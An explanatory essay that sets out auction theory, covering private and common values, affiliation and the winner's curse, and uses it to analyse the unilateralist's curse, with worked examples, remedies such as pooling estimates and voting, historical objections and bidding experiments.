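# Private-value and common-value auctions as models of AI risk that depends on who acts

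## What separates common, private and affiliated values in an auction?

Auction theory studies how people bid when each of them knows something the others do not. Governments and firms use it to sell oil leases, timber, bonds and radio spectrum, and the 2020 Nobel prize in economics went to Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson of Stanford University, who helped build it. Much of the theory depends on whether the object for sale is worth the same to every bidder, so that they differ only in their guesses about its value, or is worth more to some bidders than to others.

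Suppose several AI developers could each release a dangerous model without the others' consent. The developer most optimistic about the release will tend to go ahead, much as the most optimistic bidder tends to win an auction, and its optimism is then probably excessive. But this inference assumes that the release has the same consequences whoever makes it. If one developer's safeguards really are better, the release is closer to a private-value good, such as a painting that one buyer happens to love, than to a common-value good, such as an oil field.

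### Private values

Most of this section uses three auction formats. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In an English auction, the price rises openly until one bidder remains. In all three, each bidder has a signal, meaning some private and usually imperfect evidence about the object, such as a geologist's survey, an appraiser's opinion, or the bidder's own reaction to seeing it.

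A private value differs between bidders and does not depend on what the others know. The standard example is a painting that a collector buys to enjoy at home. In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) point out that the painting's value is no longer purely private if the buyer may resell it, enjoys it partly because other people admire it, or may be buying a fake. They think the private-value assumption fits non-durable consumer goods best.

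William Vickrey, who founded this part of the theory in 1961, showed that a bidder with a private value in a second-price auction can do no better than to bid exactly what the object is worth to her. Say that a painting is worth $5,000 to a collector. If she bids $6,000, the change matters only if the best rival bid is between $5,000 and $6,000, and then she wins and overpays. If she bids $4,000, it matters only if the best rival bid is between $4,000 and $5,000, and then she misses a bargain. She doesn't need to predict what her rivals will bid. The same is true in an English auction, where she stays in until the price reaches $5,000.

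In a first-price auction she would bid less than $5,000, because she would gain nothing from winning if she paid her full value. How much less depends on how strong she expects the competition to be. This is one kind of bid shading (bidding below one's estimate of the object's worth), and she does it only for profit. She knows what the painting is worth to her, and winning gives her no reason to revise that value.

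### Common values and the winner's curse

A common value is the same for every bidder, but each can only estimate it. In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Wilson (2020) traces his interest to a case study of an offshore oil lease auction. Vickrey's bidders knew what the object was worth to them, but the oil companies had to estimate how much oil lay under the tract and what it would cost to extract, and much of the answer was the same for all of them. Wilson published a simple model of such an auction in 1969.

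The oil industry was learning the same lesson at greater expense. Ed Capen, a geophysicist at Atlantic Refining, told the American Association of Petroleum Geologists' magazine, *AAPG Explorer*, that in the early 1960s the company won virtually everything it bid on at one sale in the Gulf of Mexico and was short of money for a couple of years afterwards. Before the next sale, everyone tried to fix the problem separately. The geologists lowered their odds of success, the geophysicists reduced the size of their targets, the research department took off another 30 percent or so, and the company bought nothing. Capen and two colleagues, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, eventually developed a statistical approach to the bidding, and their 1971 paper, *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, gave the winner's curse its name.

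Their idea was that a company's estimates can be right on average and still be wrong for the leases it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper, explains that this happens because a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. The paper put the hypothesis into a formal model and found that it held much more generally. The winner's curse is the loss a bidder suffers by ignoring that winning means the others estimated the common value lower.

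A simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a lease is worth $100 million to any company, and each company's survey gives an estimate that is right on average, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is $20 million. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of several tends to be too high. According to a University of Washington table of normal order statistics, the largest error averages 0.56 standard deviations with two companies, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. The highest estimate of this lease therefore averages about $111 million with two companies, $123 million with five and $131 million with ten.

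Nobody in the example is biased or careless. The most optimistic company is the one whose error was largest, and a large error is more likely when there are more companies. The winner can still have underestimated. With two companies, both surveys are too low one time in four, so even the higher one is an underestimate. With ten companies, all the surveys are too low about one time in a thousand.

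Suppose every company bids its own estimate. In a first-price auction, the winner loses the full amount of its error, which averages $11 million with two companies, $23 million with five and $31 million with ten. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest estimate. With two companies, that price averages about $89 million, so the winner makes a profit on average even though its survey estimate was too high. With five companies the winner loses about $10 million on average, and with ten about $20 million.

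Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, has names for these outcomes. In version 1 of the curse the winner loses money, and in version 2 the object turns out to be worth less than the winner's estimate, which can happen even when the winner still comes out ahead. The label wobbles in another way too. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, complains that many theorists use it for the gap between the naive estimate and the corrected one, even when the bidders have allowed for the gap in full and lose nothing. On the definition used here, a bidder who makes the allowance has escaped the curse. (How often real bidders manage this is an empirical matter, and the record is poor for beginners.)

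### Valuing the object as if one had won

The remedy is to ask a different question. A company that asks "what is this lease worth, given my survey?" is asking about a lease that it may never own. Its bid has consequences only if it wins, so it should ask what the lease is worth given its survey and given that it has won. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the scientific background to the prize, writes this out for two bidders. Let V be the common value and let X₁ and X₂ be the two estimates, each equal to V plus an error. Before the auction, bidder 1's best guess of V is X₁. If higher estimates lead to higher bids, then bidder 1 wins only when X₂ < X₁, and

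E[V | X₁, X₂ < X₁] < X₁.

If a company learns that its rival's estimate was lower, it should expect the lease to be worth less than its own estimate. In the example above, if the companies know nothing about the lease beyond their surveys, the right reduction equals the average error of the highest estimate, which is 0.56 standard deviations with one rival, 1.16 with four and 1.54 with nine. Companies usually know more than this, such as how much oil similar tracts tend to hold. Then even a company with no rivals should lower an unusually high estimate towards the average, and a company whose estimate is higher than those of several rivals should lower it further.

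In a first-price auction, a bidder has to shade for this reason and also, like the collector, to leave room for a profit. Thaler notes that additional rivals push these two considerations in opposite directions. With more rivals, a bidder should bid lower because winning is stronger evidence of having overestimated the value, but also higher because a bid that leaves a wide profit margin is more likely to lose. Solving the lease example for the equilibrium, the point at which no company gains by changing how much it shades, separates the two effects (amounts in millions of dollars below the company's own estimate).

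| Bidders | Correction for having won | Profit margin | Total shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 24 | 35 |
| 5 | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| 10 | 31 | 4 | 35 |

As the number of rivals grows, the total shading changes little and in no consistent direction, but it shifts from mostly margin against one rival to nearly all correction against nine. Someone who only watched the bids could easily miss this shift, and a company used to bidding against one or two rivals would have little idea why it should feel differently about beating nine. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, whom Thaler quotes, wrote that a bidder should feel "Ill" if he "won against 50 others."

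### A model with both kinds of value

The painting and the oil lease are extreme cases. Most objects lie in between and have interdependent values, which may differ between bidders and depend partly on the other bidders' signals. A collector who likes a painting but might sell it in ten years has an interdependent value. So does one who would pay less for it after learning that a rival's expert doubted the signature.

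Milgrom and Weber built a model that contains all of these. There are n bidders, and bidder i sees a signal Xᵢ. There may also be other facts that bear on the object's worth and that no bidder has seen, such as the amount of oil in the ground or the future price of a painter's work. Call these S. The value of the object to bidder i is then

Vᵢ = u(S, Xᵢ, the other bidders' signals),

where u never falls when any of its ingredients rises. For private values, drop S and set Vᵢ = Xᵢ, so that each bidder's signal simply is her value. For a common value, let S be a single number and set Vᵢ = S for everybody, so that the signals matter only as evidence about S. Anything else that fits the formula is an intermediate case. One restriction is worth keeping in mind: the function u is the same for all bidders and treats them symmetrically. The model allows one driller to turn out to have lower costs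 than another, but not for everyone to know beforehand which driller is the better one.

In the equilibrium of a second-price auction in this model, a bidder whose signal is x should bid what the object would be worth to her if the highest signal among her rivals were also x. This follows from the same reasoning as the collector's bid of $5,000. Raising a bid slightly changes the result only when the best rival bid is almost level with it, so the bid has to be right in that situation.

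With a private value, the rule gives Vickrey's answer, because the bidder's value is x whatever her rivals have seen. With a common value, the rule usually calls for a correction. In the lease example, a company should take about $14 million off its estimate when there are five bidders and about $22 million when there are ten. With two bidders it should take off nothing, since two equally good surveys that agree on a figure give no reason to change it. The same rule covers both cases, and a correction is needed only when the rivals' signals bear on the bidder's own value.

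### Affiliation is a different matter

So far the signals have mattered for what they imply about value. One can also ask whether they tend to move together. Milgrom and Weber's term for this is affiliation, and their rough description is that a high value of one bidder's estimate makes high values of the others more likely. With two bidders whose signals can only be high or low, affiliation means that

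P(both high) × P(both low) ≥ P(only the first high) × P(only the second high).

Suppose two signals are both high with probability 0.4, both low with probability 0.4, and mixed in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.1. The signals are strongly affiliated because the product of the two matching probabilities, 0.16, is much larger than the product of the two mixed probabilities, 0.01. When signals can take many values, a similar inequality has to hold across their whole range, so affiliation is a stronger condition than positive correlation. Independent signals satisfy it with equality, and Milgrom and Weber count them as a limiting case.

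The surveys of the oil lease are affiliated even though their errors are independent, because a rich tract raises all the estimates. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) has another example, in which AI models bid for the right to answer users' queries. Their values move together if they all tend to do well on easy queries and badly on hard ones.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* does not require one model's success on a query to change what the query is worth to another model.

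Affiliation and interdependence are separate properties, and either can occur without the other. Affiliation concerns how the signals are distributed, whereas interdependence concerns whether one bidder's signal bears on another bidder's value. They are easy to confuse, partly because the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and many economists use "affiliated values model" for Milgrom and Weber's whole framework, which has both.

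Values can be affiliated without being interdependent. Two collectors want a painting purely for their own walls, and both grew up with the taste of the same period, so their values follow the probabilities above. A collector who loves the painting can infer with probability 0.8 that her rival loves it too, but this doesn't change how much she expects to enjoy it herself. *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions* (2011) studies this setting, in which private values may be statistically dependent, and treats affiliation as a testable property of the data.

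What a bidder infers about her rivals can still affect her bid, depending on the format. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), which studies auctions for the profits from ordering transactions on a blockchain, gives the bidders private values that share a common factor. In the second-price and English formats, a bidder still does best to bid her true value, whatever her rivals do. In a first-price auction, a bidder with a high value should expect her rivals to have high values too, and therefore tougher competition than if the values were independent. This changes her profit margin, but she has no winner's curse to correct for.

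Values can also be interdependent when signals are uncorrelated. *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (Goeree and Offerman, 1999) uses a model in which the common value is the average of the bidders' independent signals. This might suit a licence to operate in a new market, where the resale price will reflect what everybody in the trade believes. Suppose there are two bidders, and each signal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A bidder with a signal of 80 expects her rival's to be 50 on average, so she values the licence at 65. If she wins because her signal was higher, her rival's was between 0 and 80, or 40 on average, and the licence is worth 60 on average. Winning lowers her estimate even though she could learn nothing about her rival's signal from her own. The winner's curse therefore comes from interdependence, and correlation between the bidders'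 opinions is not enough to establish it.

In an English auction, bidders can see each other drop out, and how they should respond depends on whether the value is common or private. Wilson studied an English auction with a common value and found that a bidder whose estimate started out unbiased gradually discovers, as others drop out, that it was extreme. He then lowers the price at which he will drop out himself. For a collector with a private value, the same departures may change her view of how high the remaining bidders will go, but she should still stay in until the price reaches her own value.

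### When the wrong bidder wins

In a pure common-value auction, the total value created is the same whoever wins, since the object is worth the same to every bidder. With purely private values, the total depends on who wins, and in the symmetric case the usual formats all give the object to the bidder who values it most. Goeree and Offerman show that when values have both common and private parts, the object can go to a bidder who would create less value with it, which doesn't happen in either of these pure cases. For example, oil companies bidding for a tract face the same oil, but one may have better technology and so lower costs. A company with ordinary technology and an overoptimistic survey can then outbid the company with better technology.

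In Goeree and Offerman's model, the company with higher costs can win the auction. For example, two companies bid for a lease whose oil is worth the average of their estimates, and the winner pays its own drilling costs. Company A estimates the oil at $120 million and has costs of $30 million. Company B estimates it at $80 million and has costs of $15 million. Goeree and Offerman find that, under mild conditions on how costs and estimates are distributed, the bidder with the highest score wins, where the score is its estimate divided by the number of bidders, minus its costs. A scores $30 million and B scores $25 million, so A wins. The oil is worth $100 million whichever company drills, so after drilling costs the lease is worth $70 million to A but would have been worth $85 million to B.

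Both companies may have bid rationally, each fully allowing for what winning would imply. But a single bid reflects both how good the tract looks and how good the company is at drilling it, and nobody can tell from the bid how much each contributed. This problem gets worse as the common part becomes more uncertain. Goeree and Offerman find that in the limit, where uncertainty about the oil far outweighs the differences in cost, the auction does no better at picking the right company than drawing lots.

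## Why does the unilateralist's curse resemble the winner's curse, and what corrects it?

An oil company that overestimates a tract's value loses mostly its own money. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same reasoning to well-meaning people whose mistakes affect everybody. In one of its examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help other laboratories develop defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the whole field knows.

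That case is hypothetical, but the paper also gives real ones. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought one or two dozen rabbits from England to Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits then. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### A model of well-meaning actors

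Suppose that N actors can each take a step without the others' consent, and that each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. The step has a true value V*, positive or negative, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus a random error, independent of the other actors' errors, and she goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V* is negative, one actor rightly holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N of them do so with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that somebody takes the harmful step is therefore

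1 − F(−V*)^N.

If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an actor goes ahead only when she overestimates the step's value by more than one standard deviation. A lone actor does this 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 29 percent with two actors, 50 percent with four, 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten. It rises even though each actor's judgement is just as good and the step is no more harmful. Unless there is a limit to how wrong an actor can be, the chance approaches 100 percent as the number of actors grows.

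The group rarely makes the opposite mistake of passing up a good step. If V* is +1, a lone actor passes it up 16 percent of the time, but all five actors do so only about once in ten thousand times. So the group errs almost entirely by taking bad steps, although each member is as likely to underestimate a step's value as to overestimate it.

Bostrom and colleagues call this excess of harmful steps the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't depend on selfishness, since everyone in the model acts for the common good, or on bias in the individual estimates. If people also tend to be optimistic about their own projects, more harmful steps will follow, but a lone actor would have that problem too. They see the curse as the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, which holds that the majority of a large group is nearly always right if its members err independently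 and are right more often than not. Where anyone can act alone, however, the most optimistic member decides, and that member is likely to be further off in a large group than in a small one.

Steps that others can reverse do less damage, but they still cause problems. People waste effort on undoing them, the harm may occur before anyone notices, and two camps may keep reversing each other's steps. The curse can also prevent good steps when any single actor can block them. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of the five decides. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from an honest mistake about what the resolution would do.

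### Where the likeness to an auction ends

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the step is "independent of *who* undertakes" it. This makes the step a pure common-value object, like the oil under a tract. The other scientists' restraint is therefore evidence about the same value the optimistic scientist is trying to estimate. If she could publish more safely than they could, their restraint would be evidence about only part of that value.

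The two models are the same up to this point, but only the auction has a price. A bidder can shade her bid, while an actor with an HIV paper can only publish or keep quiet. Bidders shade their bids both to protect a profit margin and to correct for the winner's curse. Only the second reason applies to the actor, because she is acting for the common good and has no profit margin to protect.

In the unilateralist's curse, everyone also shares the result. A company that is outbid for a dry tract loses nothing, whereas the scientists who kept quiet face the same epidemic as the one who talked. This makes the mistake more serious, but it removes a conflict of interest. Unlike rival oil companies, which have good reason to hide their surveys from one another, actors who all want the same result have good reason to share what they know, if they can.

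The third difference is that an auction has one winner, while several scientists may publish. If two of them do, neither one's choice changed the outcome. A bidder should ask what the object is worth if her estimate was the highest. But an actor with the highest estimate may have changed nothing, because someone slightly less optimistic would have gone ahead anyway, so she should ask what the step is worth if she is decisive, meaning that no one else will take it.

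This makes the problem a closer relative of jury voting than of bidding. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror can prevent a conviction, just as one scientist can publish. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled jurors who vote strategically. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. If those others are voting on the evidence as they see it, eleven of them disagree with her, and she may reasonably vote to convict even though her own reading of the evidence points to innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that, once jurors think like this, a unanimity rule can produce many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. (In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), a large fraction of the subjects did vote for the equivalent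 of conviction against their own information.)

The scientist with a favourable view of the HIV paper is in the same position as the juror who doubts the defendant's guilt. Each can settle the matter alone, and each one's choice changes the outcome only when everyone else would choose the opposite. Armstrong (2012) makes the same connection in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, describing the problem as unanimity in reverse.

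### Comparing notes

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as the remedy. Anyone who acts for the common good and could take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group is no longer expected to take or block too many steps. People can reach this level of caution in several ways, all of which involve deferring to peers. They let the judgement or restraint of other capable actors influence their own beliefs, or only their own actions.

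The most obvious correction is for the actors to share their estimates. If five actors act on the average of their estimates, their errors largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.45. The chance that they take the harmful step with V* = −1 then falls from 58 percent to about 1 percent, and they are equally unlikely to miss a good step of the same size. This method uses the available evidence more fully than any other in the 2016 paper.

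It also requires the most from the people involved. They may not know who else is in the same position, and communication takes time. In the HIV case, some of them may want to keep secret the very information they would have to share. People who have seen all the same facts and discussed them often still disagree. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must reach the same conclusion if they start from the same prior beliefs and their conclusions are common knowledge among them. But real people start from different assumptions, and it's hard to make everyone's honest conclusion common knowledge.

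Discussion also matters for the jury comparison. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to the jury models and supports the unanimity rule. Much of the pessimism about unanimous juries comes from models in which jurors, unlike real ones, can't talk before they vote.

### Asking what follows if nobody else acts

Actors who cannot talk to each other can still allow for the curse by thinking about when their choice matters. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious they should be in a simple case, where the values of possible steps follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each actor's estimate has an error with the same standard deviation. Each actor goes ahead only if her estimate exceeds a threshold. The best threshold is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

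The threshold for two can be checked by following one of them through the reasoning. She has an estimate of exactly 0.54. If she were alone, she would halve it, because in this set-up a high estimate owes as much to error as to a good step, and would expect the step to be worth 0.27. That is enough to go ahead. But if the other actor uses the same threshold, her choice matters only when his estimate was below 0.54. Averaged over all the estimates he might then have had, the expected value of the step is zero, and with any lower estimate of her own it would be negative. In symbols, the best threshold satisfies

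E[V* | her estimate is T, every other estimate is below T] = 0.

With four actors, each conditions on the other three not acting, which raises the threshold for acting to an estimate of 1. If V* = −1, at least one of them takes the step half the time under the naive rule, but only about 9 percent of the time with the higher threshold.

People who share the same aim don't need anyone to enforce such a rule. Armstrong proved that when identical actors can't communicate, the best strategy they could all follow is also a Nash equilibrium, so none of them could improve the result by departing from it alone.

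*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises this point more than the 2016 paper does. It accepts the formal result but argues that informal discussions treat the curse as affecting any group of well-meaning actors, when in the model it affects only those who act on their own impression without considering what it would imply if their choice were decisive. Its proof uses a simpler version of the HIV case. Publication is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each of n scientists has a favourable or unfavourable signal that is correct with probability p > 1/2. They all want the right decision and regard the two possible mistakes as equally bad.

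Suppose that every scientist follows her own signal, and consider one whose signal is favourable. If anyone else publishes, her choice makes no difference, so she can assume that nobody else will. But then all n − 1 of her colleagues must have had unfavourable signals. Her own signal multiplies the odds that publication is good by p/(1 − p), and each colleague's silence divides them by the same amount. One silent colleague cancels her signal and n − 2 are left over, so that

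P(good | decisive, favourable signal) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)).

With three or more scientists, this probability is below one half. If there are three and signals are right 75 percent of the time, her own signal gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour. Her two colleagues' silence changes the odds to 3 to 1 against, so the probability that publication is good is 25 percent. With fifteen scientists, it is less than one in a million. She should keep quiet, so following one's own signal cannot be an equilibrium.

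Always staying silent can't be an equilibrium either. If all the others would stay silent whatever they had seen, she learns nothing from their silence. Her own signal still gives a 75 percent probability that publication is good, so she should publish. But if everyone reasons this way, silence becomes informative again.

The solution is to randomise. In the equilibrium that the essay derives, a scientist with an unfavourable signal always stays silent, and one with a favourable signal publishes only some of the time. A silent colleague may therefore have had either signal. For fifteen scientists with 75 percent accuracy, each should publish on a favourable signal about 15 percent of the time. At that rate, the silence of fourteen colleagues counts 3 to 1 against publication, which cancels a scientist's own favourable signal and leaves her indifferent between publishing and not. *The Unilateralist's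 Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the 2016 paper, describes the same strategy in a note about actors who see a red or a green light. With only two possible signals, an actor can't wait for a stronger one, so she acts less often instead of raising her threshold.

If all fifteen scientists followed their own signals, somebody would publish a harmful paper 99 percent of the time. When they randomise, this falls to 43 percent, but they also fail to publish a good paper 18 percent of the time. As the group grows, the two figures settle at about 42 and 19 percent, so the essay is right that harm doesn't become inevitable as rational actors multiply. Even so, fifteen rational and well-meaning scientists do slightly worse than one. Harmful and good papers are equally common in the example, so the group makes the wrong decision 30 percent of the time, whereas one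 scientist following her own signal would be wrong 25 percent of the time.

Randomising has another weakness, which follows from a corollary in Armstrong's paper. As long as the others keep to 15 percent, each scientist is indifferent between publishing and withholding, so she could publish on every favourable signal without lowering the average result. She therefore has no incentive to follow the rule. If several scientists notice this and publish more often, the original curse starts to return.

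The 15 percent also depends on the two mistakes being equally bad, which is hardly true of a pathogen. Suppose that wrongly publishing is five times as bad as wrongly staying silent. A scientist would then want odds of at least 5 to 1 that publication is good, but her signal gives only 3 to 1, so in equilibrium nobody publishes. This keeps a harmful paper from appearing, but it also blocks a good one, even if thirteen of the fifteen scientists had favourable signals. If they shared their signals, two more favourable than unfavourable ones would be enough, since that would give odds of 9 to 1. The case for sharing signals is therefore, if anything, stronger when the stakes are high and everyone is careful.

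Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do these calculations in practice. Each actor would need to know roughly how many others are in the same position, how accurate their estimates are and whether they are reasoning in the same way. The value of a real action is also seldom a single number.

### Votes, deciders and institutions

People who can't adjust their beliefs reliably can still agree on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this approach "comply in action, defy in thought". A scientist may still believe that publishing is a good idea, and even argue for it, as long as she doesn't publish on her own.

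Their simplest example of a correction is to let the tallest person decide while everyone else stays out of it. This removes the curse because height has nothing to do with optimism, so the group makes exactly the mistakes that one person would make. Armstrong had noted that actors could plausibly do better with different roles than with identical strategies. For example, the fifteen scientists' best shared strategy without communication is wrong 30 percent of the time, but letting one designated scientist decide while the other fourteen do nothing lowers this to 25 percent.

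A majority vote uses everyone's judgement instead. With fifteen scientists who are each right 75 percent of the time, the majority is wrong less than 2 percent of the time. The table compares the methods for five actors whose errors are normally distributed. Its last column shows each method's average result as a share of what actors who knew V* would achieve. The average covers steps of every size, distributed as in the threshold calculation.

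| Rule for five actors | Take a harmful step (V* = −1) | Miss a good step (V* = +1) | Share of the best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | 53% |
| One designated decider | 16% | 16% | 71% |
| Each uses a threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 5% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 88% |
| Pool estimates and act on the average | 1% | 1% | 91% |

Voting loses little compared with pooling, even though it reduces each estimate to a yes or a no. It also limits the influence of anyone whose estimate is wildly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues describe the designated decider as nearly as good as the threshold rule, which seems a little generous on these figures. But the decider doesn't need to understand probability or know how many others there are. An obvious weakness is that the group's decision reflects the decider's biases as well as her judgement.

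Who should vote is harder to settle. Those who could take the step are often easy to identify, which is an advantage of counting only them. But some people may be unable to take it because they judged it harmful and never developed the means, and excluding them tilts the vote towards action. People who would suffer the consequences may also have a moral claim to a vote. There are also arguments for excluding some who could act. If four of five countries agree to abide by a vote on geoengineering and the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair for the fifth to help decide what the others may do.

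When a vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if she thinks most of those able to take the step would favour it. She may well guess wrong, since people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Imagining the vote still helps if she realises that she is more optimistic than most, because she will then see that the majority would probably vote against the step.

Existing institutions often correct for the curse already. Laws assign many decisions to a government, a court or a regulator, and professions develop their own customs. After two studies that some people thought could help develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice on them. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium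 held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to an institution only if the curse would disappear if everyone did so. National laws may fail this test when a step affects the whole world, because each country can decide for itself whether to allow the step. The country with the most favourable view is the most likely to allow it, so governments face the same problem as scientists.

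### Objections from practice and history

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions manage the problem in many of the situations where it might arise. Most cities could afford to pump sulphates into the stratosphere to cool the planet, so under the model somebody is almost certain to try it. Armstrong thinks a city is very unlikely to start such a project against the objections of the rest of the world. Governments usually negotiate at length before acting on matters like pollution, and in doing so they share information and estimates much as they should under the model.

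He also points out that society makes good use of people who overestimate their ideas. Suppose a researcher screening molecules by computer finds a promising malaria drug, but the program flags possible side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage, because drug development includes many later tests designed to find such problems. Entrepreneurs likewise pursue projects that most people think are worthless. Those people are usually right, but everyone benefits from the projects that turn out to be valuable.

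These examples show the limits of the model more than any mistake in it. The malaria researcher is not decisive, since others can still stop the drug, and an entrepreneur's failure mostly harms her and her investors. Armstrong expects the curse to matter where such protections are weak. His examples are rare disasters, which societies prepare for badly, poorly regulated industries, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, and new technologies, which governments seldom regulate in advance. He thinks future AI belongs in all three categories. Bostrom and colleagues' advice on institutions answers much of his objection. They recommend deferring to an institution where the curse would lift if everyone did so, and using the other corrections where no such institution exists. The disagreement is mainly about how common those latter cases are.

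Daniel Ellsberg is a more awkward case because he leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, revealing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the other people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among them, he would have kept the papers secret, which many people would think was the wrong outcome. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote need not be limited to people with a security clearance. A wider public might well have voted for the leak.

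The reply is reasonable, but it lets a would-be leaker choose whose votes count, and so often choose the result. Outsiders also can't judge secret documents they haven't read. Bostrom and colleagues deal with this in the 2013 version by suggesting that the insider imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the contents, but her guess may depend heavily on her own opinion, which the vote was supposed to correct. It might be better to ask why Ellsberg's colleagues held back. If they did so to protect their careers or out of loyalty to the government, their silence was weak evidence that the leak would do harm. Silence is informative in the model because everyone is assumed to be trying to serve the common good.

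The 2013 version raises a related worry about groups that are already powerful. Suppose several mafia bosses run a cartel that any one of them could destroy by leaving. The rest of society is better off if each boss decides for himself whether to stay. A norm of conformity would help them stay together, particularly if they have convinced themselves that the cartel serves the common good.

A broader objection is that unilateral action has mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and that it isn't clear whether the world would have been better off if everyone had followed the paper's principle of conformity. In the 2013 version they concede that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this embarrassing. One could add Harriet Tubman, who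 helped people escape from slavery, or Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands before delivering babies. Dissenters already have to overcome social pressure, the risk of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better idea. On this view, such a general principle would be one more obstacle to progress, and people already understand the dangers in the areas that do need special caution, such as weapons technology.

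Some of these examples fit the model less well than others. Slaveholders' opposition to Tubman didn't come from a more pessimistic estimate of the common good, so it gave her no reason to doubt herself. Semmelweis is a better example, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But he could try handwashing in one clinic, count the deaths and stop if it didn't help, whereas someone who publishes the recipe for a pathogen can't test the effects on a small scale first or take the recipe back.

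The authors offer three answers of their own. The first is that people may remember selectively. If unilateral successes are rarer but more spectacular than the failures, people will remember the successes and overestimate the average outcome. The second is that the curse may have offset an opposite bias. If scholars of the past deferred far too much to authority, a tendency for the most optimistic person to go ahead could have moved the world closer to the right amount of independent action. The third, which appears only in the 2013 version, is luck, since a gambler can win while making bad bets. Luck could last for several centuries if the outcomes are closely connected, because all the separate decisions may then amount to a single large bet on science and innovation, which happened to succeed.

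What someone should do now depends on which answer is right. If the good record is due to luck, she should follow the principle. If the curse has been compensating for too much conformity, removing it could make things worse as long as people are still too conformist. The authors compare this to putting a new boot on one foot and leaving an old moccasin on the other. They suspect that scientists are no longer much biased towards conformity, because prizes and reputations now go to people who are original and publish first, and that the curse may therefore be more dangerous in science than ever. They offer this as a plausible guess and give no measurements to support it.

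## Do bidders and decision makers correct for the curse in practice?

In an experiment published in 1983, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to MBA students at Boston University. Each jar was worth $8 to whoever won it, but the students didn't know this, and their guesses averaged only $5.13. The winning bids still averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. Kagel, whose survey describes the experiment, notes that a handful of very high bids greatly raised the average winning bid. The students also had no practice, and they didn't find out the result of one auction before bidding in the next. Many economists would expect such bidders to learn quickly or run out of money.

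### Auctions with practice and feedback

Kagel and Dan Levin ran auctions in which bidders could learn. The experimenters drew a value at random and gave each bidder a signal that was equally likely to fall anywhere within a known distance of it. If the distance was $12 and the object was worth $100, the signals lay between $88 and $112. Anyone who bid $12 below her signal could not lose money. The highest signal would exceed the true value by $7.20 on average with four bidders and by $9 with seven. After each auction, everyone saw all the bids, the signals behind them and the true value. Bidders paid for losses out of a starting cash balance and had to stop if they used it up.

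The table shows the winner's average profit in first-price auctions from several of these experiments, alongside the profit predicted in equilibrium. The precision of the signals varied between experiments, so each result is comparable only with the prediction beside it.

| Bidders | Actual profit | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
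| Some experience, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced, groups of 4 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced, groups of 7 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

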